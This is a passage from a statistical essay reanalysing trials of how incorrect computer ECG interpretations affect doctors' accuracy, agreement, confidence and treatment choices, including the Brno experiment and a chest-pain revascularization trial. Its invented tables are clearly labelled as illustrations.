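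By the same arithmetic, a new experiment needs a standard error of about 3 points to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 8.4 points. Reducing the standard error from 5.6 points to 3 takes roughly three and a half times as much information, which has to come from more readers and more wrong statements.

In the trial reported in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, incorrect computer statements significantly increased residents' agreement with them, from 34.6% to 67.7%. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a difference that chance could explain. The trial therefore doesn't show that incorrect statements significantly reduced accuracy, though the paper's title and the highly significant effect on agreement make it easy to cite it that way.

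### How agreement can rise by 33 points while accuracy falls by 8

As in the invented atrial fibrillation case, part of the explanation is that readers who would have been wrong anyway can switch to the computer's error without lowering their accuracy. But that can't be the whole explanation here. With the wrong statement in view, accuracy was 48.3% and agreement was 67.7%. These add up to 116%, so some readings must have been counted as both correct and in agreement with the error.

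Scoring by findings removes the contradiction, because one interpretation can contain both a true finding and a false one. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation and no sign of a heart attack, but the computer prints "inferior infarct", meaning damage to the lower wall of the heart. A resident who writes "atrial fibrillation, inferior infarct" has reported the true finding and agreed with the false one. If accuracy is the share of true findings that readers report, the false finding doesn't lower the resident's score.

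The two percentages, 48.3% and 67.7%, may have different denominators, because the number of true findings on a tracing need not equal the number of wrong statements about it. Whether or not they do, a one-point rise in agreement with the wrong statements need not mean a one-point fall in accuracy.

The invented figures below show one way to get close to the published ones. Each condition has 100 readings, and each reading concerns one true finding and one wrong statement.

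| What the reader reports | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The true finding only | 42 | 20 |
| The true finding and the computer's error | 15 | 28 |
| The computer's error only | 20 | 40 |
| Neither | 23 | 12 |
| **Accuracy (first two rows)** | **57** | **48** |
| **Agreement (second and third rows)** | **35** | **68** |

Agreement rises by 33 and accuracy falls by 9. The number of readers with a fully correct interpretation, in the top row, drops by 22 points, from 42 to 20, which neither summary measure shows. Many other combinations would give the same totals, so the real drop may have been smaller or larger, but the example shows how much an accuracy score can miss when it does not count false additions.

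A false "inferior infarct" can lead to tests and drugs for the patient whether or not the doctor also noticed the atrial fibrillation. The increase in agreement is arguably the better measure of harm for false alarms like this one, and the loss of true findings is the better measure for missed diseases. An experimenter who scores by findings should record both and publish the four-way table.

The residents agreed with the wrong statements 67.7% of the time when shown them, but they made the same errors 34.6% of the time unaided. The statements therefore account for only about half of the agreement (33.1 percentage points).

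### Telling right statements from wrong ones

When the residents could see the computer's statement, they were right 68.1% of the time where it was correct and agreed with it 67.7% of the time where it was wrong. Being right where the computer is correct means giving the same finding, so the residents seem to have followed the computer about two times in three, whether it was right or wrong.

The residents in the 2003 trial were better at telling the computer's correct findings from its errors when they couldn't see its statements. Without them, their readings included the correct findings 53.1% of the time and the errors 34.6% of the time, a gap of 18.5 points. Seeing the statements raised the first rate by about 15 points and the second by about 33, which narrowed the gap to 0.4 points.

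This comparison treats accuracy on one group of findings and agreement with another group of statements as the same kind of measure. If Tsai and colleagues counted them differently, some of the match is a coincidence. The errors also had more room to grow because they started from a lower base. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the residents checked each statement against the tracing and kept the correct ones, because agreement should then have risen more for the correct statements than for the wrong ones.

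On their own, the residents got only about half the findings right, so it would be reasonable for them to give weight to a program that is usually correct. But giving every statement the same weight makes their results depend entirely on how often the program is wrong. On this evidence, the residents lacked the partial protection that readers have against worse software when they can pick out its errors.

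### Some findings belong to neither group

Without seeing the computer statements, the residents got 48.9% of all findings right. They got 53.1% right among findings with correct statements and 56.7% among those with wrong ones. If these two groups made up all the findings, the overall average would lie between their averages. There must therefore be a third group, on which the residents did worse, unless Tsai and colleagues averaged the groups and the total in different ways.

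This group must make up at least about 8% of all findings, because a smaller group could not have brought the average down to 48.9% even if the residents had got every finding in it wrong. If they got 30% of them right, the group would have to make up at least 18% of all findings, and if they got 40% right, about a third.

The aided figures narrow things down further if one assumes that the statements made no difference to this third group. The 6.5-point overall gain must then come from the 15-point rise on some findings, less the 8.4-point fall on others. For each possible share of wrong statements, only one set of shares fits:

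| Findings with a wrong statement | Findings with a correct statement | Findings in neither group | Unaided accuracy in the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 49% | 44% |
| 10% | 49% | 41% | 42% |
| 20% | 55% | 25% | 34% |

On this assumption, the third group would make up between a quarter and a half of everything the residents had to find. Its most likely members are true findings that the software left out, so there was no computer statement about them to be right or wrong. Tsai and colleagues may instead have sorted whole computer interpretations and set aside those that were partly right. The percentages fit either explanation.

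If the third group does consist of omissions, the assumption that statements made no difference to it is doubtful. A resident who sees two diagnoses printed at the top of the page may take the list as complete and stop searching for a third. Neither the 15.0-point rise nor the 8.4-point fall would include this harm from the computer's report. Correct statements would also have to make up more of the findings than the table suggests, to offset the loss and still produce the overall gain.

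The rise in accuracy with correct computer statements and the fall with wrong ones don't cover every finding scored in this trial, because the computer's report left some findings out. Anyone who weights the rise and fall by the shares of correct and wrong statements, as if those shares added up to 100%, gets a result for a report that comments on every finding, which the residents' report did not. Experimenters can avoid this gap in a new trial by sorting every true finding in advance as stated correctly, stated wrongly or left out, and reporting accuracy with and without the computer's report for each class.

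## The Brno experiment: 9,000 readings by junior doctors

In the 2003 trial, wrong statements lowered the residents' accuracy by an estimated 8.4 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no loss. In a much larger experiment at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) had 30 junior doctors read the same 100 tracings three times each. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* reported that wrong statements substantially reduced accuracy. A later paper on the same readings put the drop at 43.20% for one group of doctors and 58.95% for the other. Most of that drop, which appears to be five to seven times the earlier estimate, reflects the benefit of correct statements rather than harm from wrong ones.

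### Tracings, doctors and phases

Fifteen of the readers were cardiology fellows, junior doctors training as heart specialists, who had an average of 36 months of experience. The other 15 were fellows in fields such as haematology, oncology and gastroenterology, who had an average of 28 months. All 30 worked regularly in the hospital's emergency department, where they had to read ECGs.

The tracings covered 12 diagnostic classes. The largest named classes were atrial fibrillation or flutter (12 tracings), blocked conduction between the upper and lower chambers (11), normal (11), acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the threat of one (10), and faulty conduction within the lower chambers (10). Novotny and colleagues classed 23 of the 100 tracings as life-threatening. Since only 11 were normal, few of the wrong statements can have reported an abnormality on a normal tracing. Most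 must have replaced one abnormality with another or missed an abnormality.

| Phase | Printed with the tracing | What the fellow did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Wrote a diagnosis |
| 2 | One statement, wrong for half the tracings | Confirmed it, or dismissed it and wrote a diagnosis |
| 3 | Four diagnoses, one of them correct | Chose one |

The phases were four weeks apart. Half the fellows did Phase 1 before Phase 2 and half did them the other way round, but everyone did Phase 3 last. They worked on paper, in random batches of 20 tracings, with no time limit, and did not learn their results until the end. They rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10.

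Two experienced cardiologists then gave each answer one of the four grades, from correct to dangerously incorrect. In one of their examples, the tracing showed a heart attack in the side wall of the heart and right bundle branch block, a conduction fault. Naming both was correct, and naming only the heart attack was almost correct. Naming a heart attack of the wrong type in the wrong place was incorrect. Naming only the conduction fault was dangerously incorrect, because the patient would miss urgent treatment.

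### Agreement with right and wrong statements

When the single statement was correct, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the non-cardiology fellows 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows agreed 30.7% of the time and the non-cardiology fellows 42.3%.

The cardiology fellows accepted correct statements almost three times as often as wrong ones, and the non-cardiology fellows about twice as often. Novotny and colleagues take the results as confirmation that fellows very often accepted statements whether or not they were correct, but these rates fit that description poorly. The Brno fellows were much better at telling right statements from wrong ones than the residents in the 2003 trial, who had followed both about two-thirds of the time.

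Perhaps they were more skilled, or grew wary because half the statements were wrong. The wrong statements may also have been easier to reject. Novotny and colleagues call them intentionally incorrect but don't say how close they were to the truth.

The 30.7% and 42.3% also have no baseline, whereas the residents' baseline was 34.6% without statements. The Brno fellows wrote out their diagnoses in Phase 1, so someone with the original answer sheets could provide one by counting how often those diagnoses matched the wrong statements of Phase 2.

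### What the drops of 43.20% and 58.95% compare

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the 9,000 readings in *Automation bias in medicine*. According to their abstract, the accuracy of the cardiology and non-cardiology fellows "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95% respectively" when a wrong statement was present. The abstract doesn't give the baseline for these drops, though most people would assume it was unaided reading, since the experiment had an unaided phase. The figures could also be either percentage points or relative decreases.

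An invited talk on the same readings, at a conference in April 2018, settles both questions. The summary of *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* gives the accuracy with each kind of statement, and subtraction does the rest:

| | Correct statement | Wrong statement | Difference in points | Relative decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 84.86% | 41.66% | 43.20 | 50.9% |
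| Non-cardiology fellows | 86.38% | 27.43% | 58.95 | 68.2% |

The differences in points match the published drops to the second decimal, so the drops are in percentage points and compare readings with wrong statements to readings with correct ones. Each drop combines the gain from correct statements with the loss from wrong ones, as does the 59.9-point drop in the mammography experiment.

The figure of 43.20 points overstates the harm done by wrong statements. It would be correct only if cardiology fellows got about 85% of these tracings right on their own, and they get far fewer right.

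### Separating the rise from the fall

Novotny and colleagues published a logistic regression that makes it possible to separate the two effects. It estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4.

The model gave an odds ratio of 1.40 for readings with no statement, 4.43 for readings with four diagnoses and 10.87 for readings with a correct statement. Wrong statements are apparently the baseline, since they have no ratio of their own and a model like this has to leave out one condition and compare the others with it. The accuracies from the 2018 talk support this. With both groups combined, they give an odds ratio of about 11.3 for correct statements against wrong ones, close to the model's 10.87.

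Like the 43.20 points, the 10.87 compares a correct statement with a wrong one, so it overstates the benefit of a correct statement over none. The ratio for a correct statement against none is 10.87 / 1.40, or about 7.8. For a wrong statement against none, it is 1 / 1.40, or about 0.71.

Converting an odds ratio to an accuracy requires a starting accuracy. The middle column below uses an illustrative unaided accuracy of 50%. The last column uses 34.5%, the average of the two groups' accuracies when the computer statement was wrong.

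| Condition | Odds ratio | Accuracy if unaided were 50% | Accuracy starting from 34.5% with a wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | 1 (baseline) | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| No statement | 1.40 | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Four diagnoses | 4.43 | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Correct statement | 10.87 | 88.6% | 85.2% |

With either starting value, wrong statements lower accuracy by about 8 points and correct ones raise it by about 40.

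Real unaided accuracies are available as a check. Novotny and colleagues describe their experiment as a continuation of an earlier investigation. In that investigation, 15 cardiology fellows and 14 non-cardiology fellows read 100 tracings, sorted into 12 classes, with no statement. The cardiology fellows got 48.9% correct and the others 35.9%. The average is 42.4%, almost exactly the 42.5% that the odds ratios imply, so the two sets of unaided readings are probably very similar or even the same. With these values, one can estimate a rise and a fall for each group:

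| | Cardiology fellows | Non-cardiology fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (earlier investigation) | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy with a correct statement | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy with a wrong statement | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| **Rise** | **36.0 points** | **50.5 points** |
| **Fall** | **7.2 points** | **8.5 points** |

On these estimates, the harm from wrong statements accounts for about a sixth of the 43.20-point drop and a seventh of the 58.95-point drop. The estimated falls are also close to the 8.4 points in the 2003 trial, but some of the match must be luck because the two experiments differ so much in scoring and tracings.

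### How firm is the fall of about 8 points?

The statistical evidence for a fall is stronger than in 2003. Novotny and colleagues compared each fellow's scores between conditions and found significant differences in both groups. The 95% interval for the unaided odds ratio is 1.23 to 1.60, which corresponds to a fall of roughly 5 to 11 points.

That interval is probably too narrow. It is almost exactly as wide as the standard formula would give if the 3,000 unaided readings and 1,500 readings with a wrong statement were all independent, but these readings came from only 30 people and 100 tracings.

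The model also adjusts for confidence, which a computer statement can itself change. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.19. If wrong statements lowered confidence by half a point, the adjustment would remove part of their effect, and the full odds ratio would be about 1.53 instead of 1.40. At an unaided accuracy of 50%, wrong statements would then lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points instead of 8.

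A larger uncertainty is how the wrong statements were assigned to tracings. Half of the statements in Phase 2 were wrong, but it is unclear whether each tracing carried a correct statement for some fellows and a wrong one for others. If the same 50 tracings carried wrong statements for everyone, the rise and the fall come from different tracings, and every estimate above assumes that the two halves were equally hard.

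If cardiology fellows would have got 53.9% right unaided on the 50 tracings with wrong statements, 5 points above their average, the fall in their accuracy would be 12.2 points. If they would have got 43.9%, 5 points below it, the fall would be 2.2 points. A random split of the tracings could easily produce a 5-point difference. If accuracy varies between tracings with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a set that runs from normal hearts to rare rhythm disorders, the average of a random half will be within 5 points of the average of the whole about 95% of the time. The difference could be larger if the experimenters chose the tracings deliberately, for instance by giving wrong statements to those for which a believable mistake was easiest to invent.

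Fixing this requires no new readings. Every fellow read all 100 tracings unaided, so an analyst with the data could calculate unaided accuracy on just the tracings that carried wrong statements.

### Answer sheets and grades

Changing the answer sheet between phases could have affected the rise more than the fall, because a fellow who confirmed a correct statement also received the experimenters' complete wording.

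Complete wording mattered because "almost correct" was a separate grade. In the earlier investigation, correct and almost correct answers together made up 70.1% of readings by cardiology fellows and 55.0% of readings by the others. So in about a fifth of unaided readings, the fellow had the essential diagnosis but omitted a minor detail. Confirming a correct statement would supply the detail and raise the grade to "correct", even if the fellow learned nothing from it about the patient's main problem. Had the graders accepted almost correct answers throughout, the rise could have been as small as 15 points for cardiology fellows and 31 for the others, instead of 36 and 50.

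Counting only fully correct answers may hide some of the harm done by wrong statements. A fellow who would have written an almost correct diagnosis but instead confirms a wrong statement has made a serious mistake, yet the share of correct answers stays the same. With a wrong statement, 41.7% of the cardiology fellows' readings were correct and 30.7% agreed with the error. The remaining 27.6% were either almost correct or wrong in some other way. The fall in answers that were correct or almost correct could therefore range from about 1 point, if nearly all of that remainder was almost correct, to 28 points, if none of it was. Experimenters who use several grades should report the fall for each sensible cut-off.

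The agreement rates don't quite fit the accuracies either. The cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of correct statements but were correct in only 84.86% of the same readings, although a reader who agrees with a correct statement should also be correct. The graders may have counted some correct statements as incomplete, or the two figures may be different kinds of average. Neither explanation would change the results much, but the gap of nearly 5 points is worth resolving before anyone relies on the second decimal place of these figures.

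Memory of earlier phases could also have shrunk both effects, in spite of the four-week gaps and the reversed order for half the fellows.

### Did the non-cardiology fellows suffer more?

Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more, citing the non-cardiology fellows' greater tendency to agree with computer statements. The drops of 58.95 and 43.20 points seem to support this conclusion.

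Those drops differ by 15.75 points, mainly because correct statements helped the less expert doctors more. On the estimates above, 14.5 of these points come from the rise and only about 1.2 from the fall. Correct statements brought both groups to about the same accuracy (the small remaining difference had a p-value of 0.801), and the non-cardiology fellows had started 13 points lower, so they had more to gain.

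The wrong-agreement rates are better evidence for the claim, but still not strong. The non-cardiology fellows agreed with wrong statements 11.6 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 0.13. The 95% interval, estimated with the same rough conversion used for the 2003 trial, runs from about 3 points less often to 27 points more often. A real difference of 11.6 points is entirely possible, but 15 doctors in each group were too few to establish it.

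Even a firmly established difference in agreement would not show its cause. Non-cardiology fellows make more mistakes unaided, so they would match a planted mistake more often by coincidence. They may also have had no better diagnosis to offer. When cardiology fellows rejected a wrong statement, they gave the correct diagnosis about 60% of the time, compared with about 48% for non-cardiology fellows. (This assumes that no reading counted as both correct and in agreement with the wrong statement.) For a doctor who can't identify the rhythm, the printed answer may be the best available guess, so accepting it isn't obviously a bias.

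The non-cardiology fellows started lower and lost a larger share of their correct answers, about 24% compared with 15% for the cardiology fellows. That relative loss may matter more to a hospital that relies on such doctors at night. But the percentages are based on falls of 8.5 and 7.2 points, and neither estimate is precise enough to rank the two groups.

### Confidence as a warning sign

The Brno ratings give little support for a hospital rule that would catch misled readings by asking doctors to seek a second opinion when they feel unsure. Novotny and colleagues measured the rank correlation between confidence and grade, which is 1 if more confident readings always have better grades and 0 if there is no relation. For unaided readings it was 0.21 in both groups. With wrong statements it was 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for non-cardiology fellows. (The abstract gives the overall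 correlation as about 2, which is impossible and presumably a misprint for 0.2.) Cardiology fellows were more confident than non-cardiology fellows even when their readings were dangerously incorrect.

Because people use rating scales differently, Bond and colleagues rescaled each fellow's confidence ratings to that fellow's own range. This improved the correlation only slightly. They also trained a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from confidence, age, experience and specialty whether a reading was correct. The best tree was right 64.67% of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 58% of the time.

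Bond and colleagues also conclude that wrong statements reduce confidence. Here the missing baseline causes trouble again. These are the average ratings that Novotny and colleagues report for readings that were correct:

| | No statement | Correct statement | Wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 7.95 | 8.40 | 7.76 |
| Non-cardiology fellows | 6.96 | 7.47 | 7.05 |

Both groups were less confident when the computer statement was wrong than when it was correct. Compared with having no statement, wrong statements hardly changed confidence, with cardiology fellows 0.19 points less confident and non-cardiology fellows 0.09 points more confident. Most of the difference between wrong and correct statements therefore came from correct statements raising confidence.

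These averages include only fellows who reached the right answer. When the computer's statement was wrong, those fellows had overruled it, and they may have been unusually sure of themselves. The table omits fellows whom the statement misled, though their confidence matters most for a warning system.

One of the averages also looks faulty. Novotny and colleagues give the 7.76 a standard deviation of 4.04, while the other standard deviations are all around 2. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings that average 7.76 can't have a standard deviation above about 3.9. The 4.04 may be a misprint, but a single typing error in the roughly 312 readings, such as 70 for 7, would produce almost exactly that figure. The true average would then be nearer 7.56. Checking that every rating lies within the scale can catch this kind of error.

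### The case for printing several diagnoses

Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines print several possible diagnoses instead of one. In Phase 3, with four diagnoses on the page, both groups did better than they did unaided or with a single statement that was wrong half the time. They explain this by **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. A reader who sees one diagnosis looks for evidence that fits it, while a reader who sees four has to compare them and so thinks more deliberately.

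The experimenters find further support in the confidence ratings, which tracked accuracy best in Phase 3, and suggest that the fellows had become more diligent. The confidence pattern holds only for the cardiology fellows, and barely, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.21 unaided. For the non-cardiology fellows the correlation was 0.18, lower than unaided. Reading times might have revealed extra diligence, but the experimenters didn't record them.

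The fellows may also have improved simply because the list always contained the correct diagnosis and they only had to choose it. In the earlier investigation, an average of about 63% of unaided readings were correct or almost correct, and a fellow who had got that far could presumably recognise the right option among four. If the fellows learned nothing from the list and guessed at random on the remaining 37%, they would get a quarter of those right, or about 9% of the total, which would bring their accuracy to about 72%. Their actual accuracy in Phase 3, estimated from the odds ratios, was about 70%.

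So the change from writing a diagnosis to choosing one can account for the whole improvement, without any reduction in anchoring. This doesn't disprove the anchoring theory, since several causes could have contributed, but the Phase 3 results can't separate their effects. The fellows had also seen every tracing twice by then, and Novotny and colleagues accept that they may have partly trained themselves.

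The comparison with single statements is also uneven, because half of the single statements were wrong, while every list included the correct answer. Based on the accuracies above, single statements that were right about 70% of the time would have led to the same accuracy as the lists.

### When the list lacks the answer

A real program will sometimes print several diagnoses that are all wrong. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that Phase 3 did not include this situation. A randomised trial did include it, but used written patient cases instead of ECGs. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 physicians read 16 cases and gave up to three diagnoses for each. Some of them also saw a list of diagnoses that an AI system had generated from information the patient had entered.

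*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports the main results. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. In those cases, physicians with the list were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for physicians without it, a gain of 11.4 points. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians with it were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% for those without it, a loss of 7.9 points. The gain and loss nearly cancelled, leaving an overall difference of 1.1 points.

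Neither the rise nor the fall was statistically significant, and the margin of error for the fall is at least 14 points either way, so the trial can't establish that incomplete lists do harm. But the estimated fall is about as large as the fall from single wrong statements in Brno. One would expect a smaller fall if printing several diagnoses protected readers from the computer's mistakes.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment outside the ECG literature in which some participants saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation of why it was better than an alternative. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as participants who saw no alternative. The researchers suspect that whenever the suggestion was wrong, the alternative was even worse, which would have made the comparison little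 help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports more favorable results for lists. On questions where an AI model had low confidence, people who saw its top two answers gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. The researchers still call this pattern overreliance, because the help was concentrated where the model was right. By the definitions used for ECG experiments, it is a rise without a detectable fall.

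### A list built from the reader's own observations

Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, tried a different way of offering several diagnoses. Their program leads the reader through the tracing with questions about its waves and measurements before it shows any diagnosis. It then suggests every diagnosis for which the reader's answers meet at least half of the standard criteria. The list can be any length and may not include the correct diagnosis.

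The 49 participants included junior doctors, students and delegates at an ECG conference. Each was to read one set of five tracings in the ordinary way and another set of five with the program, with the sets swapped for a second group. Participants got 42.61% right in the ordinary way and 51.35% with the program, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.1852). Readings took an average of 630 seconds with the program and 109 seconds without it, though participants became faster with practice.

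The published counts make even this modest gain doubtful. Cairns and colleagues collected 160 readings with the program and broke down 139 of them by the number of suggestions, from 1 to 12. Participants were right in 58 of those 139, or 41.7%, slightly below the figure for ordinary reading. Even if all of the other 21 were right, the total would be 79 out of 160, or 49.4%, still below the overall figure of 51.35%. The overall percentage and the breakdown must therefore come from different sets of readings or different scoring.

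Cairns and colleagues also report that as many as seven suggestions improved accuracy, since participants were right 70% of the time when the program made seven. That is 7 readings out of 10. With eight suggestions, participants were right in 2 out of 8. Grouping the list lengths gives steadier numbers:

| Suggestions on the list | Readings | List contained the correct diagnosis | Participant was right |
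|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 86 | 30% | 49% |
| 8 to 12 | 47 | 57% | 32% |

The longer lists contained the correct diagnosis almost twice as often, but participants who received them were right less often. Long lists may make it hard to pick out the right answer. Or the program may have produced long lists for difficult tracings, or for participants whose observations were vague enough to fit many diagnoses. These explanations can't be separated because the program determined the length from the participant's own answers. Either way, including the correct diagnosis in a list doesn't ensure that the reader will find it, at least when the list has eight or more diagnoses.

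The experiment also cannot show what the list itself contributed, because every participant who saw one had also answered the program's questions. To test the Brno proposal properly, an experimenter would give readers the same tracings with no statement, with the software's first choice alone, and with its first choice among several others, in rotated order. Readers would write out their diagnoses in every condition, and the lists would omit the correct answer as often as the software's real lists do.

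## Chest-pain experiments: a false ischaemia statement and invented certainty scores

The 2003 and Brno experiments measured how a wrong computer statement changed the diagnosis. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain also has to choose a treatment, often within minutes. In one experiment, residents chose a treatment as well as reading the electrocardiogram. Another tested whether readers do better when the computer statement includes a certainty score.

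Ischaemia is a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle. An ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) is a heart attack that raises the ST segment, the part of the electrocardiogram between the QRS complex and the T wave. It usually happens because a clot has completely blocked a coronary artery. Revascularization is any procedure that restores the blood flow, most often by opening the artery with a balloon and a stent.

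Australia's Heart Foundation says in its guideline that an experienced clinician should review the ECG within 10 minutes of the patient's arrival and promptly identify anyone who needs urgent treatment to restore blood flow. A false alarm at that point can lead to an invasive examination of the arteries or clot-dissolving drugs that the patient doesn't need.

### One tracing and 105 residents

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short chest-pain case at a teaching conference. Each then took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts had the same ECG, but some also had a false computer statement. According to *Article review*, a blog post about the trial, the statement read "ST elevation consider inferior injury or acute infarct", followed by "ACUTE MI" between rows of asterisks.

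The residents could call the tracing diagnostic of ischaemia or infarct, nondiagnostic, or normal. They could recommend urgent revascularization, maximal drug treatment for ischaemia, or minimal drug treatment. The correct answers were "nondiagnostic" and minimal drug treatment, because the patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Her real doctors had examined her coronary arteries and found them normal.

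The mistake was believable because pericarditis can raise the ST segment too. WACHS's *Chest Pain Pathway InfoSheet ECG interpretation* (2025), a guide from a health service in Western Australia, lists pericarditis among a dozen or so alternative causes. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* cites rates of false STEMI diagnosis from 0% to 42%, depending on the software. More sensitive software can also raise more false alarms. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, AI-assisted interpretation found more STEMIs than physicians did (96.7% versus 68.3%) but gave false alarms on more of the other tracings (about 24% versus about 16%).

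The false statement had no significant effect on how the residents read the tracing (p = 0.62). However, 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, compared with 10% of those who didn't (p = 0.01). Among residents who read the tracing as ischaemia or infarct, the figures were 54% and 25% (p = 0.048).

### Did the reading really stay the same?

Despite the p-value of 0.62, the trial could have missed a change in reading, and the published figures allow an estimate of its size. *Article review* reports that 48 residents read ischaemia or infarct. The only split of 48 that fits both percentages and the p-value is 15 of 28 with the statement and 5 of 20 without it. The other results then imply groups of about 57 and 48 residents.

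| | No statement (about 48 residents) | False statement (about 57 residents) |
|---|---|---|
| Read ischaemia or infarct | 20 (42%) | 28 (49%) |
| Read ischaemia or infarct and recommended revascularization | 5 | 15 |
| Recommended revascularization, whatever the reading | 5 (10%) | 17 (30%) |

On this reconstruction, the wrong-agreement rate was about 49%, but 42% of residents made the same mistake without any statement. The 95% interval for this 7-point difference runs from roughly 12 points fewer ischaemia readings to 27 points more. An effect as large as the 8-point falls estimated in the 2003 and Brno experiments would be well within that range. Southern and Arnsten conclude that the statement affected decisions "in the absence of an effect" on interpretation, but the trial was too small to show that interpretation was unaffected.

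A small change in reading can't account for much of the change in treatment. If the statement had only raised ischaemia readings from 42% to 49%, with a quarter of those residents still choosing revascularization, the overall share choosing it would have gone from 10% to about 12%. If readings had stayed at 42% but the share of those residents choosing revascularization had risen from 25% to 54%, the overall share would have reached about 22%. Even a 27-point increase in ischaemia readings would add only about 7 points at the old treatment rate. Most of the 20-point increase in revascularization therefore seems to come from residents who gave the same broad reading but chose a more aggressive treatment.

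### How treatment can change without the reading

The simplest explanation is that the answer categories were too coarse. "Diagnostic of ischaemia or infarct" covers both a temporary shortage of blood and a heart attack, which can call for different treatment. The computer statement may have moved a resident from "probably some ischaemia" to "acute infarct", but the answer sheet would record the same reading for both.

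The statement may instead have made residents surer of a diagnosis they already favoured. Suppose a resident calls a tracing ischaemic when ischaemia seems more likely than not, but recommends an urgent procedure only at 80% certainty. If the printed statement raises the resident's estimate from 60% to 85%, the resident will now recommend the procedure without having changed the reading. Southern and Arnsten could have detected this only by asking residents for a probability as well as a category.

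Residents may also have treated the two questions differently. They may have judged only the waves when asked about the tracing, but used everything they knew, including the computer's statement, when asked about the patient. That would be reasonable if the program is usually right about heart attacks. A less flattering possibility is that they felt it was risky to send a patient home with "ACUTE MI" printed on the chart. About two residents in the statement group recommended revascularization without having read ischaemia or infarct, which would fit either explanation, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

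Better diagnostic scoring would reveal the statement's effect if the coarse categories hid a change in diagnosis, but not if the statement changed only how certain the residents felt or how willing they were to take a risk. Southern and Arnsten argue that studies of interpretation alone will underestimate the influence of wrong statements. Their warning is sensible, but one case can't show how often it applies.

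Other researchers have since scored decisions directly. *Accuracy of cath lab activation decisions for STEMI-equivalent and mimic ECGs*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a 2025 study that compared physicians with an AI program on whether to call in the team that opens blocked arteries. The study didn't measure how software influences people, but an experimenter could ask the same question about ECGs with planted statements.

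### Limits of the 2009 trial

Each resident made only one reading, so the trial avoids relying on many related readings from a few people. The 20-point increase in revascularization has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 34 points, which is wide but excludes zero. This estimate comes from one ECG of a condition that resembles a heart attack, presented with a history of chest pain. The effect could be much smaller for a clearly normal tracing.

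The allocation was quasi-random because it depended on which handout a resident happened to take rather than on a random list. The stack was concealed, so residents couldn't choose a version. But people who sit together may take neighbouring sheets. If emergency residents sat together and received more of one version, a difference between specialties could look like an effect of the statement. Residents in the same room might also have seen each other's handouts, which would tend to make the groups more alike.

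The comparison of 54% with 25% is weaker than the comparison of 30% with 10% because it includes only residents who read ischaemia or infarct. They gave that reading after seeing the handout, so the statement could have affected who entered the subgroup. In the reconstruction, about four of the 28 residents in the subgroup who saw the statement were there because of the higher rate of ischaemia readings. If those four were especially ready to believe the computer and all chose revascularization, then 11 of the other 24 (46%) also chose it. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference between 46% and 25% (p is about 0.15).

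The subgroup result is also fragile, because the p-value would have been about 0.08 if one of the 15 residents had chosen drugs instead. To test whether the statement changes treatment among people with the same reading, an experimenter could ask everyone for a reading first, then show the statement to a random half and ask everyone to choose a treatment. The subgroup would then be fixed before the statement could influence it.

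### Ninety-one clinicians and invented certainty scores

The remedy proposed in Brno was for the machine to print several diagnoses. Another option is to print a diagnosis with a certainty score. Knoery and colleagues tested this idea in an online survey, partly because certainty information had helped pilots avoid stalls in flight simulations. The 91 participants were doctors, nurses, other cardiac staff and ambulance staff, who formed the largest group. Participants had qualified an average of 17 years earlier.

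Of the 36 tracings, 12 showed a STEMI, 12 were normal and 12 were "borderline", with some abnormality but not enough to meet the criteria for a STEMI. Participants were given the same history for all of them, that of a sweaty 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. They answered yes or no to whether each tracing was consistent with a STEMI and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They completed 3,262 readings and got 75% right. Since only a third of the tracings showed a STEMI, someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 67%.

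Most tracings carried the line "Computer certainty index for a STEMI is" followed by a percentage that the experimenters had invented. Low scores ranged from 0% to 20%, medium scores from 30% to 60%, and high scores from 80% to 100%. Tracings without a score served as controls, but readers apparently still had a computer diagnosis on these, because the method describes one on every tracing.

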